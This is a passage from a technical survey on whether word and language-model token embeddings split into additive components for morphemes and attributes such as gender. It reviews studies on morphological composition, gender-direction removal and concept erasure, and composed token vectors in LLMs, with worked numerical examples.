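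They compared four ways of predicting a word:

- Stem only: use the stem's vector and ignore the rest.
- Sum: add the vectors of all the morphemes.
- Linear system: go through the morphemes in order. At each one, multiply the result so far by one matrix and add the new morpheme's vector multiplied by another.
- Recurrent network: do the same, but pass every coordinate through an S-shaped curve after each step.

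With the correct morphemes supplied, the average cosines were:

| Vectors | Stem only | Sum | Linear system | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, five words on each side | 0.376 | 0.542 | 0.568 | 0.567 |
| English, two words on each side | 0.402 | 0.635 | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| English, grammatical contexts | 0.422 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.806 |
| German, skip-gram | 0.405 | 0.711 | 0.718 | 0.712 |

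Cotterell and Schütze conclude that recurrent networks improve on simple addition, but the linear system accounts for nearly all of the improvement. For *question* + *-able*, the linear system adds one matrix times the stem vector, another matrix times the suffix vector, and a constant, so neither morpheme's contribution depends on the other. Only the S-shaped curve in the recurrent network allows an interaction between them, and it adds at most 0.002 to the cosine in English and lowers it in German.

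This result gives the linear-composition hypothesis some support, since a model that could learn interactions gained almost nothing from them. It doesn't rule out interactions, because the network may have been too simple to capture them. Cotterell and Schütze note that its ability to model transformations between vectors is limited.

The choice of vectors matters far more than the choice of rule. The highest scores come from vectors that use grammatical relations as contexts, such as being the object of a particular verb, instead of nearby words. Some of this advantage may have little to do with stems, because adverbs probably have very similar vectors of this kind, so a prediction that contains *-ly* would be fairly close to any adverb. A baseline that used only the suffix would have shown how much the stem contributes.

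The scores also differ by suffix. Words in *-ly* have cosines about 20 points higher than words in *-er*. Some errors with *-er* come from the list of morphemes, not the vectors. The data split *homer*, a home run in baseball, into *home* and *-er*, and names such as *Turner* look like derived words once they are in lower case. *Cutter* does come from *cut*, but it is also a type of boat. The prefix *re-* has similar problems with *remove* and *remark*.

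A poor fit between a word's vector and those of its proposed parts can help find the right morphemes. By spelling alone, *curious* could be *cure* + *-ous*, just as *vicious* is *vice* + *-ous*. But *curious* and *cure* occur in quite different contexts, so their vectors are evidence against this split. When Cotterell and Schütze added word vectors to a program that divides words into morphemes, the share of words it divided correctly rose from 77% to 82% for English and from 79% to 82% for German.

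### Leaving out one word at a time

Guo and colleagues looked at words with several suffixes, using ordinary word2vec vectors trained on news. They took word structures from MorphoLex, a database of 68,624 English words, and selected 278 words with three suffixes each, such as *mysteriousness* and *environmentalists*. (Some words ended up with fewer, because the researchers dropped suffixes that occurred fewer than ten times.) For *weightily*, the test works like this:

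1. Remove *weightily* from the attribute matrix A and from the table of word vectors U.
2. Solve A X = U for the other 277 words, which gives a vector for each root and suffix.
3. Add the vectors for *weight*, *-y* and *-ly*.
4. Compare the sum with the actual vector of *weightily*, then put the word back and leave out the next one.

Three other words on the list are enough to see how this can work. *Weightiness* supplies the root and *-y*, while *mysteriously* and *mysteriousness* differ only in their last suffix. If the hypothesis is right,

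weightily ≈ weightiness + mysteriously − mysteriousness

With the invented vectors (6, 1), (1, 8) and (2, 5), adding the first two and subtracting the third gives a prediction of (5, 4). If the actual vector is (5, 2), the squared error is 4 and the cosine is 0.96. The least-squares calculation combines many such sums and differences, including ones that use *weightlessly* and ones that use the pair *studiously* and *studiousness*, so it is a kind of analogy test that uses the whole list at once.

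The loss, a measure of prediction error, was 39.85 for the real vectors and at least 43.91 in 100 runs with shuffled morphemes. The average cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.44, higher than in any of the shuffled runs. The correct word was among the ten nearest to the prediction more often than in the shuffled runs. Guo and colleagues say that word2vec vectors can be decomposed "fairly well", but call the values low overall.

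### What the result shows

The true morphemes beat all 100 shuffles, which would be very unlikely if the vectors and the attributes were independent. The result therefore rejects independence, which *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) states as the null hypothesis of an earlier version of the test. But vectors can depend on morphemes without being sums of them. If adverbs in *-ly* had similar vectors and the roots contributed nothing predictable, the true morphemes would still beat the shuffled ones.

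The loss is only 9% below that of the best shuffle. A cosine of 0.44 corresponds to an angle of about 64 degrees. Even when scaled to the best length, such a prediction accounts for only 0.44² = 19% of the actual vector's squared length. The other 81% is at right angles to the prediction. This remainder could include interactions between morphemes, additional senses and other peculiarities of the word. It could also be noise, since words like *voyeuristically* are rare and skip-gram has little text to learn them from.

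The choice of words probably makes the score worse. The list includes *surgically*, *farcically* and *tangentially*, whose roots seem to occur in no other word on the list. If we leave out such a word, no remaining word contains its root, and the pseudo-inverse gives that root a vector of zeros. The prediction then uses only the suffix vectors, so a low cosine for these words is not evidence against additivity.

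The published description is also inconsistent. The matrix has 45 columns for roots and suffixes. The 17 suffixes leave only 28 columns for roots, but the listed words have many more roots than that. If 45 is correct, many words had no column for their root, even when other words on the list shared it. The cosine of 0.44 is therefore a poor guide to how additive English words are, although the comparison with shuffled morphemes remains valid.

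Guo and colleagues also ran canonical correlation analysis on 15,342 words and 81 suffixes. This method looks for a weighted sum of the suffix columns and a weighted sum of the vector coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible. With so many weights to choose, it finds some correlation even in shuffled data, but the true pairs gave substantially higher correlations. They got the same result when they compared word2vec with vectors trained on WordNet's network of word relations, using 25,781 words. Word2vec vectors therefore contain information about both form and meaning that a linear calculation can extract. Like the success of a linear classifier, this does not show that a suffix contributes the same vector to every word.

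The same leave-one-out method gave better results for whole sentences. Guo and colleagues took 2,458 sentences labeled with concepts such as "location" and "genre", averaged the vectors of sentences with the same combination of concepts, and predicted each of the 90 averages from the others. For SBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, the average cosine was 0.78, and the right combination was among the five nearest 59% of the time. Shuffling the concept labels reduced these figures to 0.49 and 4%. An OpenAI embedding model did about as well, while Llama 2 had a cosine of 0.94 but a shuffled baseline of 0.82. These cosines can't be compared with the 0.44 for words, because averaging removes much of what is specific to each sentence. High cosines can also be meaningless, as an untrained BERT model scored 0.988 with both true and shuffled concepts.

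### Plurals that depend on the noun

Earlier measurements of plural offsets did not show whether the differences between them were noise or followed a pattern. *Semantic properties of English nominal pluralization* (Shafaei-Bajestan, Moradipour-Tari and colleagues, 2022) found that the offsets cluster by the noun's meaning, even though English uses the same plural endings for all kinds of noun. The offsets for fruits, for example, resemble each other more than they resemble the offsets for other classes of noun.

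"Plural" interacts with the noun's class when the plural offset differs between classes. Suppose the offset is (1, 3) for every fruit and (3, 1) for every animal. With equal numbers of fruits and animals, the best single plural vector is (2, 2). Its error is (−1, 1) for every fruit and (1, −1) for every animal. Adding more nouns would reduce random errors but not these.

Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues therefore predict a plural by adding the average offset for the noun's class, which works better than adding one fixed plural vector. We can still call this a sum, but it needs separate components for "plural of a fruit", "plural of an animal" and so on. The hypothesis is interesting because it describes many words with few components, so it becomes less interesting as we distinguish more classes.

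An ending can also be represented by a matrix instead of a vector. *Affixation in semantic space* (Marelli and Baroni, 2015) models the vector of *nameless* as the vector of *name* multiplied by a matrix for *-less*. The offset between the stem and the derived word then depends on the stem. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate turns (1, 3) into (2, 3) and (4, 1) into (8, 1), so the offsets are (1, 0) and (4, 0). This flexibility requires many more numbers, since a matrix for vectors with 300 entries contains 90,000. For English plurals, Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues found that matrices predicted the direction, but not the length, of the vectors better than class averages did.

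### Inflection and derivation

Even with these differences between nouns, inflection is more regular than derivation. Anyone who knows *dine* can work out what *dines* means, but would not necessarily guess that a *diner* can be a kind of restaurant. Bonami and Paperno (2018) compared how much the differences between related words vary from pair to pair, and found inflection more predictable. This agrees with the higher pairing consistency that Fournier and colleagues later found for inflectional offsets.

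*Idiosyncratic frequency in derivation vs. inflection* attributes the difference to how people store words. A derived word has its own entry in the mental lexicon, so it can gradually acquire senses and uses that its base does not have. Inflected forms do this much less often. If this is right, a word's frequency should also be harder to predict from a derivational relative than from an inflectional one, which would let researchers study the difference without word vectors.

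Inflectional attributes could still interact. *Why are paradigms not just systems of feature oppositions* (2025) describes a test of this on verb forms that differ in number and aspect (whether the verb presents an action as ongoing or completed). The test averages the vectors of all verbs in each of four forms, such as the first person singular and plural in both aspects. It then computes the difference between singular and plural for each aspect and measures the distance between the two differences. If number and aspect contribute independently, that distance should be zero. This is the same calculation as *king* − *man* − *queen* + *woman*, except that each term is an average over many verbs, so the peculiarities of a single word have little influence.

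### German and French

*Modeling morphology with Linear Discriminative Learning* (2021) used German nouns to compare word2vec vectors with simulated vectors that are sums by design. The simulated vector for *Aalen*, a form of the word for "eel", was the sum of a vector for *Aal*, one for plural and one for dative, plus a little noise. A program learned to map the sounds of a word to its vector and was then tested on inflected forms that were not in its training data. Its accuracy on these new forms was 51% with the simulated vectors and 0.3% with word2vec.

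If real German vectors were nearly exact sums, the two results should have been much closer. The study attributes the gap to the way people's use of inflected forms in texts varies considerably from word to word, and concludes that the simulated noise was probably unrealistically small. In the opposite task, producing a new form from its vector, word2vec did slightly better than the simulation, with 21% correct.

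Liu and Lareau (2025), in *Disentangling lexical and grammatical information in word embeddings*, split French words into a lexical vector, shared by all forms of a word, and a grammatical vector, shared by all forms with the same grammatical features. Their 14,472 word forms came from example sentences, and the vectors came from CamemBERT, a French language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. For plural nouns, the method works like this:

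1. Average the vectors of all plural nouns to get a first estimate of the plural vector. Do the same for the singular.
2. Subtract the plural or singular vector from each form, then average the results for each noun to get its lexical vector.
3. Subtract each noun's lexical vector from its forms, then average the results over all plural forms to get a better plural vector, and likewise for the singular.
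4. Repeat the last two steps until the vectors settle, which usually takes five or six rounds.

Each round reduces the total squared error, so for nouns the method approaches the least-squares solution of A X = U without solving the equation directly. Repeating the rounds helps because the first plural average also reflects which nouns happen to occur in the plural.

Subtracting the grammatical vectors brought differently inflected forms of the same word 8% to 14% closer together. Most of the distance remained, partly because the forms came from different sentences. Liu and Lareau did not hold any words out, so they tested the grammatical vectors on the same forms they had used to estimate them, which gave the vectors an advantage. They report only distances because cosine similarity often led to different conclusions. They argue that distance is more reliable here because subtraction changes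 a vector's length as well as its direction.

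## Does removing the gender component remove gender?

The tests so far compared component vectors or added them up, but we can also subtract one. If one component holds all the gender information in a word's vector, subtracting it should leave a vector with none. Researchers have mostly tried this to remove stereotypes, so gender is by far the best-studied attribute for this test.

*Queen* is female by definition. The definition of *nurse* doesn't specify gender, but people use the word more often for women, and its contexts reflect this. Under the linear-composition hypothesis, the vector for *queen* contains the female component, but the vector for *nurse* may or may not.

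### Finding a gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used word2vec vectors trained on Google News and scaled to length 1. They computed the offsets of ten word pairs, including *she* and *he*, *woman* and *man*, and *Mary* and *John*. The offsets are not parallel, which they attribute to chance in the word counts, different associations of each pair, and some words having more than one meaning. For example, *man* is also an exclamation and a verb, and a new law can *grandfather* an old arrangement.

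To reduce the influence of any one pair, they took the first principal component of the ten offsets as the gender direction, g. It accounts for most of the offsets' variance, and the other components are much weaker. Variance is measured from zero, so the first component would account for 100% if the ten offsets were identical, and each component would account for 10% if they were all at right angles to each other. More than half therefore shows that the offsets agree well, at least for ten hand-picked pairs. The rest of the variance comes from the parts of the differences between *she* and *he*, *woman* and *man* and so on that would remain after removing g.

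Bolukbasi and colleagues also asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and words that are gendered by stereotype, such as *sewing*. They predicted each word's gender by whether its vector was closer to *she* or to *he*, and were right for 92% of the words gendered by definition and 89% of those gendered by stereotype. The offset between *she* and *he* thus reflects both definitions and stereotypes.

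### Subtracting it

Removing g from a word vector v uses the projection explained at the start:

new vector = v − (v · g)g

Here are four invented vectors, with g = (0.6, 0.8) pointing from male to female:

| Word | v | v · g | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| receptionist | (2.8, 0.4) | 2 | (1.6, −1.2) |
| captain | (−2, −1) | −2 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| boss | (−2.8, −0.4) | −2 | (−1.6, 1.2) |

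All four new vectors are at right angles to g, so by this measure they have no gender left. But *nurse* and *receptionist* still have a positive first coordinate, while *captain* and *boss* still have a negative one.

Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted g only from words that are not gendered by definition. For pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*, they instead replaced the part of each vector outside g with the average of those parts. The two words then differ only along g, and *babysit* is equally far from both. This step makes the offsets of the treated pairs exactly parallel, so the finished vectors can't be used to test whether the original ones fit the hypothesis.

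### What was left

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender remained in these vectors. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, so their results concern only gender associations. They labeled each word by which side of the *he* − *she* direction its original vector was on.

| Test | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the labels, 1,000 most gendered words | 99.9% | 92.5% |
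| Classifier accuracy, 4,000 test words | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Correlation between a word's original projection and its share of male neighbors | 0.741 | 0.686 |

The clustering program divided the words into two groups without labels. The classifier, an SVM that can draw curved boundaries, was trained on 1,000 other words. Chance is 50% for both. Gonen and Goldberg got similar results for a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in the last coordinate, which the user then deletes. The classifier was still right 96.53% of the time on these shortened vectors.

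Removing the gender direction changes most similarities between words very little. *Nurse* is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to male ones, but it is still near *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. One exception is the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball*, 67% of which Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed to gender.

The four invented words suggest how this can happen. Suppose the remaining direction separates care and office work from positions of command. *Nurse* is on one side because of what nurses do, and would be there even if half of all nurses were men. But as long as text associates these jobs with women, a classifier can predict a word's gender association from the kind of job, even if every vector is an exact sum and we have subtracted exactly the right female component. These results therefore show that a word's gender association can be read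 from other parts of its vector, but they do not count against a shared female component.

The design also makes some residue likely for any attribute, because Gonen and Goldberg chose the words with the most extreme projections and directions in a word-vector space are usually correlated. The most extreme words along an arbitrary direction might therefore be easy to tell apart even after its removal. Running the same test on an arbitrary direction would have shown how much of the residue is specific to gender.

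### Removing more than one direction

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a program find the directions to remove. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the word vectors.
2. Remove the direction or directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

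They used GloVe vectors for the 7,500 most male, 7,500 most female and 7,500 neutral words, again labeled by their projection onto *he* − *she*. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. It was 54.4% after ten rounds, compared with 80.7% after removing the offsets of ten hand-picked pairs. The clusters also disappeared. The neighbors changed less, with the correlation between original projection and male neighbors falling from 0.852 to 0.734 for names of professions.

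Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that gender takes up dozens to hundreds of directions. If this were true of the attribute itself, it would rule out a single female component. But the number of rounds depends on the method. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same mean vector. With two groups, we can always achieve this by removing one direction, the difference between the two means.

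In the example, the female words average (2.4, 0.7) and the male words (−2.4, −0.7). The difference is (4.8, 1.4), or (0.96, 0.28) when scaled to length 1. Removing this direction puts *nurse* and *boss* at the same point, (−0.11, 0.38), and *receptionist* and *captain* at (0.11, −0.38), so no classifier can recover the gender of these four words. The direction a classifier learns usually differs from the difference between the means, so removing it leaves the means unequal and another round of removal is necessary.

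The direction that worked here is 37 degrees away from g because it combines gender with the kind of job. So the best direction for erasing an attribute from a particular list of words is not necessarily the component those words share.

LEACE, the method of Belrose and colleagues, makes the group means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. It stretches the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, removes the differences between the means, and then undoes the stretching. It removes at most one fewer direction than there are groups. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, it removed 17 directions, while 20 rounds of iterative projection removed 360 and still left some information that classifiers could use. On BERT vectors of short biographies, LEACE reduced linear classifiers to chance on gender, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

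The same holds for word vectors. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues repeated the GloVe experiments with a single projection based on the group means (*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, 2022). It kept linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as the 35 rounds did and changed the words' neighbors less. The 35 rounds did better on one test of stereotyped associations.

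### What nonlinear classifiers still find

Giving the two groups equal means does not always remove all information about gender. Suppose that after erasure the female words are at −2 and 2 on a line, and the male words are at −1 and 1. Both groups average zero, so training a standard linear classifier would produce only a constant guess. But a rule that labels a word female if it is more than 1.5 from zero gets all four right. Even a linear rule, which labels only words above 1.5 female, gets three of the four right. The theorem allows this because it covers the error that training minimizes, not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that a linear score may still rank the members of two groups better than chance when their means are equal.

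In real vectors, much of the gender information remains. After the 35 rounds of Ravfogel and colleagues, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried seven ways of erasing gender from GloVe vectors, most of them designed to stop classifiers with particular kinds of curved boundary. After each one, a small neural network still identified gender with 97% accuracy. Changing a classifier's settings could also defeat the erasure. Accuracy averaged 59% when the erasure and the classifier used the same polynomial function, but was 98% when the classifier used a polynomial with different settings.

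Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, had earlier tested whether the gender component is linear. They generalized the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues so that it could also remove curved structure, and subtracted gender from all words. After linear removal, an SVM still classified 70.2% of words correctly with word2vec and 75.7% with GloVe. The curved versions were no better overall, and after one of them the SVM still classified 91.4% correctly with GloVe. Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace is a suitable assumption. Their results show that this particular generalization gains nothing, but with accuracies so far above 50%, the linear version clearly misses some gender information too.

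Gender can be hidden from nonlinear classifiers, but other information is lost with it. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, first applied LEACE to GloVe vectors and then looked for a projection that makes the whole distributions of male, female and neutral words alike, not only their means. When they kept 125 of the 300 dimensions, a neural network could tell male from female words only 51.8% of the time, and the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64. To defeat every classifier, the projection has to remove anything that helps to predict gender, including differences in topic, so the 175 discarded dimensions need not encode only gender.

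*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a neural network that encodes each vector without its gender and can rebuild the original when given the gender. On BERT vectors of biographies, this reduced the accuracy of predicting gender to about 56%, close to chance, and kept the accuracy of predicting profession at about 74%. The best earlier method kept profession accuracy at only 56% to 61% at the same level of erasure.

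In their theory, a vector is some function of the attribute and of everything else, and the linear-composition hypothesis is the special case in which this function is addition. The attribute can be erased completely without other losses if everything else is statistically independent of it. Otherwise, some of what we want to keep also reveals the attribute, and we have to either leave some information about the attribute in or lose some of the rest. This is the case for gender in a vocabulary where *nurse* is associated with women.

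*MANCE* (2026) gives more direct evidence on whether the gender direction is the same everywhere. It compared the overall gender direction in language models' internal states with directions estimated around individual examples, and found average angles of 52 to 56 degrees between them. If every female example differed from its male counterparts by the same vector, these angles should be close to zero. However, the local estimates are noisy, and nearby examples also differ in ways other than gender, so the angles probably exaggerate the disagreement.

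### Queens and nurses

Researchers have hardly run the removal test on words that are gendered by definition. Gonen and Goldberg excluded these words, Bolukbasi and colleagues forced their offsets to be parallel, and the later GloVe studies chose words by projection without separating those gendered by definition from the rest. So the best evidence that *queen* and *woman* share a component is still the agreement among offsets.

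A fairer removal test would use pairs such as *actor* and *actress*, whose members are alike in most other respects. We could estimate the female and male components from some pairs, subtract them from the female and male words in the others, and see whether a classifier can still tell the two groups apart. Differences in topic would be of little use to the classifier, and any consistent difference that remained between the groups would be evidence of interaction. If the hypothesis held exactly, the two words in each pair would have identical vectors after the subtraction. The ten offsets of Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that the vectors would become much closer but not identical.

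Existing tests show that removing one gender direction does not remove every trace of gender from a vocabulary. They do not show whether all female words share one component, because the remaining traces could mean that the words don't share one or that gender correlates with other attributes. It may be impossible to separate these explanations for *nurse*, since English has no word with the same meaning that differs only in its association with women.

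## Do the token embeddings of language models split the same way?

A large language model stores a vector, called a token embedding, for each entry in its vocabulary. Like word2vec vectors, token embeddings are dense lists of numbers learned from text, and we can add, subtract and average them. Because they are part of a working model, we can also test how the model responds to a composed vector. For example, we can add a past-tense component to the vector for *walk*, put the sum into the model, and see whether it produces *walked*. With word2vec, we can only measure how close the sum is to the stored vector for *walked*, and we have to choose how close counts as a match.

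### Two tables of vectors

Many tokens are only parts of words. The usual way to build a vocabulary is to start with single characters and repeatedly merge the most frequent pair of neighboring pieces. Common words such as *walked* end up as one token, and rarer ones such as *walkable* as two, *walk* and *able*. *Vocab Diet* (Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz, 2025) counted 24,600 whole English words among the roughly 100,000 tokens of GPT-4. Ignoring capitalization reduces the count to 17,700, and also excluding inflected and derived forms reduces it to 14,300.

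A language model uses token vectors at two points. At the start, it looks up a vector for each token of the text in an input table. Its layers then combine each vector with information from the text before it, and the resulting vector at the last position is the context vector λ. At the end, the model compares λ with another vector for each token y, γ(y), from an output table. The probability that y comes next is proportional to e^(λ · γ(y)).

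Skip-gram also uses dot products, but it looks up its context vectors in a table, while a language model computes λ from all the preceding text.

Some models use the same table for input and output embeddings. Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B use separate tables. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) found that distances between words in these models' input tables correlate only weakly with distances in their output tables. So a component estimated from the input table can't simply be reused in the output table.

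### Attribute directions in the output table

An offset between two output vectors has an exact meaning:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If *queen* − *king* equals *woman* − *man*, the odds of *queen* against *king* must equal the odds of *woman* against *man* after every text. This condition resembles the ratio condition for word2vec, and text about bees violates both.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines an attribute as having a direction if all its offsets are positive multiples of one vector, which is a weaker condition than requiring the offsets to be equal. Offsets of (0, 2) for commoners and (0, 3) for royals would meet this definition, although no single female component could produce both.

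They tested 27 attributes in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using only words that are single tokens. Twenty-two attributes came from BATS, four were pairs of languages, and one was word frequency, with pairs such as *bad* and *terrible*. For each word pair, they averaged the offsets of the other pairs with the same attribute and measured how far the pair's own offset extended in that direction. True pairs scored substantially higher than 100,000 random word pairs for every attribute except the relation between a thing and its parts. That relation had also done badly when Vylomova and colleagues clustered word2vec offsets.

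However, random pairs are an easy baseline to beat. Shuffling the second words within each attribute, as Fournier and colleagues did, would have been stricter.

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the definition to attributes without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". They represented these attributes as vectors instead of directions, which is closer to the idea of a component, and estimated the vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and Llama 3.

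### Which inner product?

As with word2vec, many different sets of vectors give exactly the same predictions, and the angles between attribute directions differ from one set to another.

Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product (a generalized dot product) that puts two attributes at right angles if they can vary freely. Gender and language can, since *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian can't, because a word can't be switched to both languages at once. If freely varying attributes are also uncorrelated across the vocabulary, a suitable choice is

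⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov⁻¹ v

where Cov is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how much they vary in each direction. Other choices would also meet the requirement, and Park and colleagues have no principle for picking one.

This formula is equivalent to stretching the space until the vectors vary equally in every direction, then taking the ordinary dot product. Suppose the output vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1. The cosine between the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) is 0.98. Dividing the first coordinate by its standard deviation of 10 turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles.

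Most of the 27 directions were nearly at right angles under this inner product. The main exceptions were groups of related attributes, such as verb forms. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, also found near-right angles where they make little sense. Words for joy were nearly at right angles to words for sadness, rather than pointing the opposite way. Nonsense categories and untrained output vectors showed the same pattern. Stretching the space pushes vectors toward right angles, and even before stretching, two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The right angles are therefore poor evidence about what the model has learned. This objection does not affect the separate comparison of held-out offsets with random pairs.

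Park and colleagues also changed a model's predictions by adding a vector computed from the gender direction to the context vectors for openings such as "Long live the". *Queen* overtook *king* as the most likely next word, while the odds of *King* against *king* stayed about the same. However, they added the vector after the last layer, where this changes the log odds of *queen* against *king* by the same amount in every context, namely the dot product of the added vector with *queen* − *king*. The experiment therefore measures the output table again and doesn't test the layers.

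### Feeding composed vectors to a model

In the published version of their study, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2026) put sums into the input table, so the composed vectors pass through all the layers. For the past tense, the method works like this:

1. Use UniMorph, a database of word forms, to find pairs such as *walk* and *walked* in which both words are single tokens.
2. Subtract the base form's vector from the past tense's vector, and average the results over all pairs. This is the transformation vector.
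3. Add the transformation vector to a base form and use the sum in place of a stored token vector.

The transformation vector is the averaged offset that Drozd and colleagues used for analogies. Each combination of grammatical features gets its own vector, so a Spanish ending that marks person, number and tense has one vector for all three. The experiments therefore don't test whether these features add up independently. English forms such as *walks*, which can be a plural noun or a verb, also have a separate vector.

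The researchers used Patchscopes to find out how the model interprets a composed vector. They gave the model a list of one placeholder repeated four times, replaced the placeholder with the vector, and let the model continue the list. The composition counted as correct if the model continued with the intended word. In a second check, they ran the vector by itself through the first ten layers and tried to read the result after each one. This check was more lenient because success at any layer was enough.

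Reif and colleagues got these results for Llama 3.1, in its version with 8 billion parameters:

| Transformation | Single tokens, read directly | Single tokens, early layers | Other words, read directly | Other words, early layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 92% | 96% | 30% | 56% |
| Past tense | 71% | 81% | 9% | 29% |
| *-ing* form | 83% | 93% | 17% | 34% |
| Comparative | 40% | 83% | 3% | 36% |
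| Capital letter | 80% | 89% | 72% | 85% |
| All derivation | 31% | 45% | 0% | 3% |

The first two columns cover words that have their own stored vector. The model can answer with the base form, as in the strict version of the analogy test, where word2vec did badly. Most inflected forms still pass. When a derived form fails, the model often produces the base word, such as *walk* instead of *walkable*.

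One reason for the better results may be that the model can produce the right word from an inaccurate vector, since its layers can correct some of the error. A correct answer shows that the model can identify the word without the part of the vector missing from the sum, but that part could still be large.

The last two columns are for words that the model normally receives in pieces. It has no stored vectors for these words to compare with the composed ones, so only a test of this kind is possible. The test is also truly held out, because the transformation vectors were computed from single-token words only. Testing on those single-token words is therefore less independent. This hardly matters for the past tense, whose vector comes from about 600 words, but it matters a great deal for *-ic*, whose vector comes from two. Half of the *-ic* vector comes from the word being tested, and the score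 was perfect for those two words but only 4% for about 400 words outside the vocabulary.

Two other models, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, gave similar results for single-token plurals (92% and 93%) and past tenses (65% and 74%) when read directly. They differed more on comparatives (47% and 87%), but there were only 30 of these.

Results for other languages vary widely. In EuroLLM, a model for European languages, direct reading succeeded for all 50 single-token Russian adjective forms and for 89% of 94 others. For German adjectives, it succeeded for only 21% of single-token forms and 7% of the others. In ALLaM, an Arabic model, it succeeded for 77% of single-token noun forms but 14% of the others.

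### Replacing stored tokens

If the sums are good enough, the model can do without the stored vectors. Reif and colleagues deleted inflected and capitalized forms from both tables and composed them when needed. On the output side, each word's score (the dot product of its vector with the model's final state h) becomes a sum:

score(walked) = h · walk + h · past tense

This imposes the condition on odds described earlier. If h · past tense is 3 after some text, *walked* is e³ ≈ 20 times as likely as *walk*, and *arrived* must also be about 20 times as likely as *arrive*. Real text doesn't always follow this rule. After "They went for a", *walk* is far more likely than *walked*, because *walk* is also a noun, but *arrive* is no more likely than *arrived*.

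In the 2025 preprint, the researchers trained only the transformation vectors, aiming to match the altered model's predictions to the original's. Derived forms and words that had failed the early-layer check kept their usual tokens, so the benchmark scores apply only to compositions that the model could already interpret. Including the words that failed would have lowered the scores by another 1.6 points on average.

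The 2026 version also trains small adaptation modules. According to a Paper Notes summary, these are in the last eight layers, and Llama 3.1's average score fell from 66.9 to 65.9 after about 10,000 tokens were freed. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the score fell from 66.5 to 63.3. In the preprint it had fallen to 58.2, so adapting the layers recovered more than half the loss. But the adaptation also makes the newer scores weaker evidence that the original model could already work with sums.

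The 2026 study frees between 10% and 40% of the vocabulary, and the upper end comes from training small models from scratch. The same summary reports that an English model with 124 million parameters did almost as well with 41.6% fewer vocabulary entries. It needed 1.09 bits to encode each byte of text, compared with 1.08 for the ordinary model. The increase was larger for Spanish, from 1.00 to 1.11.

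These small models first predict the base word, then predict the transformation from the text and the base word. The preference for the past tense can therefore differ between *walk* and *arrive*, so the output is no longer a plain sum. The models' success shows that a vocabulary of base forms and transformations is practical, but it is little evidence about whether the contributions to the output are independent.

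### Vocabulary size and training

The preprint also reports that composition works less well in models with larger English vocabularies. Offsets tend to be consistent in models with 8,000 to 10,000 English words, such as Llama 2 and Mistral, but not in those with around 40,000, such as Falcon 3 and Gemma 2. Using one table for input and output strengthens the trend. Reif and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary leads a model to memorize each form separately. The models also differ in other ways, including their training data, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

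Rare words may be part of the explanation. A larger vocabulary contains more of them, and an input vector changes through use only when its token appears in the training text. Papadimitriou and Prince tracked these changes across 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. Of the 1,000 most common words, only the top 100 fully lost the pattern of distances set by their random starting vectors. Some of what distinguishes a rarer word's vector is therefore left over from the start of training and unrelated to meaning or interaction.

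General structure appears much earlier in training. In Pythia, distances between input embeddings matched human judgments of word similarity nearly as well by step 10,000 as they did at the end of training, about 142,000 steps in. Their match with parts of speech and verb classes peaked after about 15% of training and then declined slightly. In OLMo, the match with parts of speech kept improving.

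After the first 20,000 steps in Pythia, the word pairs that moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. We would expect this if both vectors were losing leftover noise and approaching a common stem plus a small difference for number. But Papadimitriou and Prince measured distances, not offsets, so we don't know whether the remaining difference was the same for every noun. They suggest that the two forms move together because the model is learning what the noun means.

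### Adding word pieces

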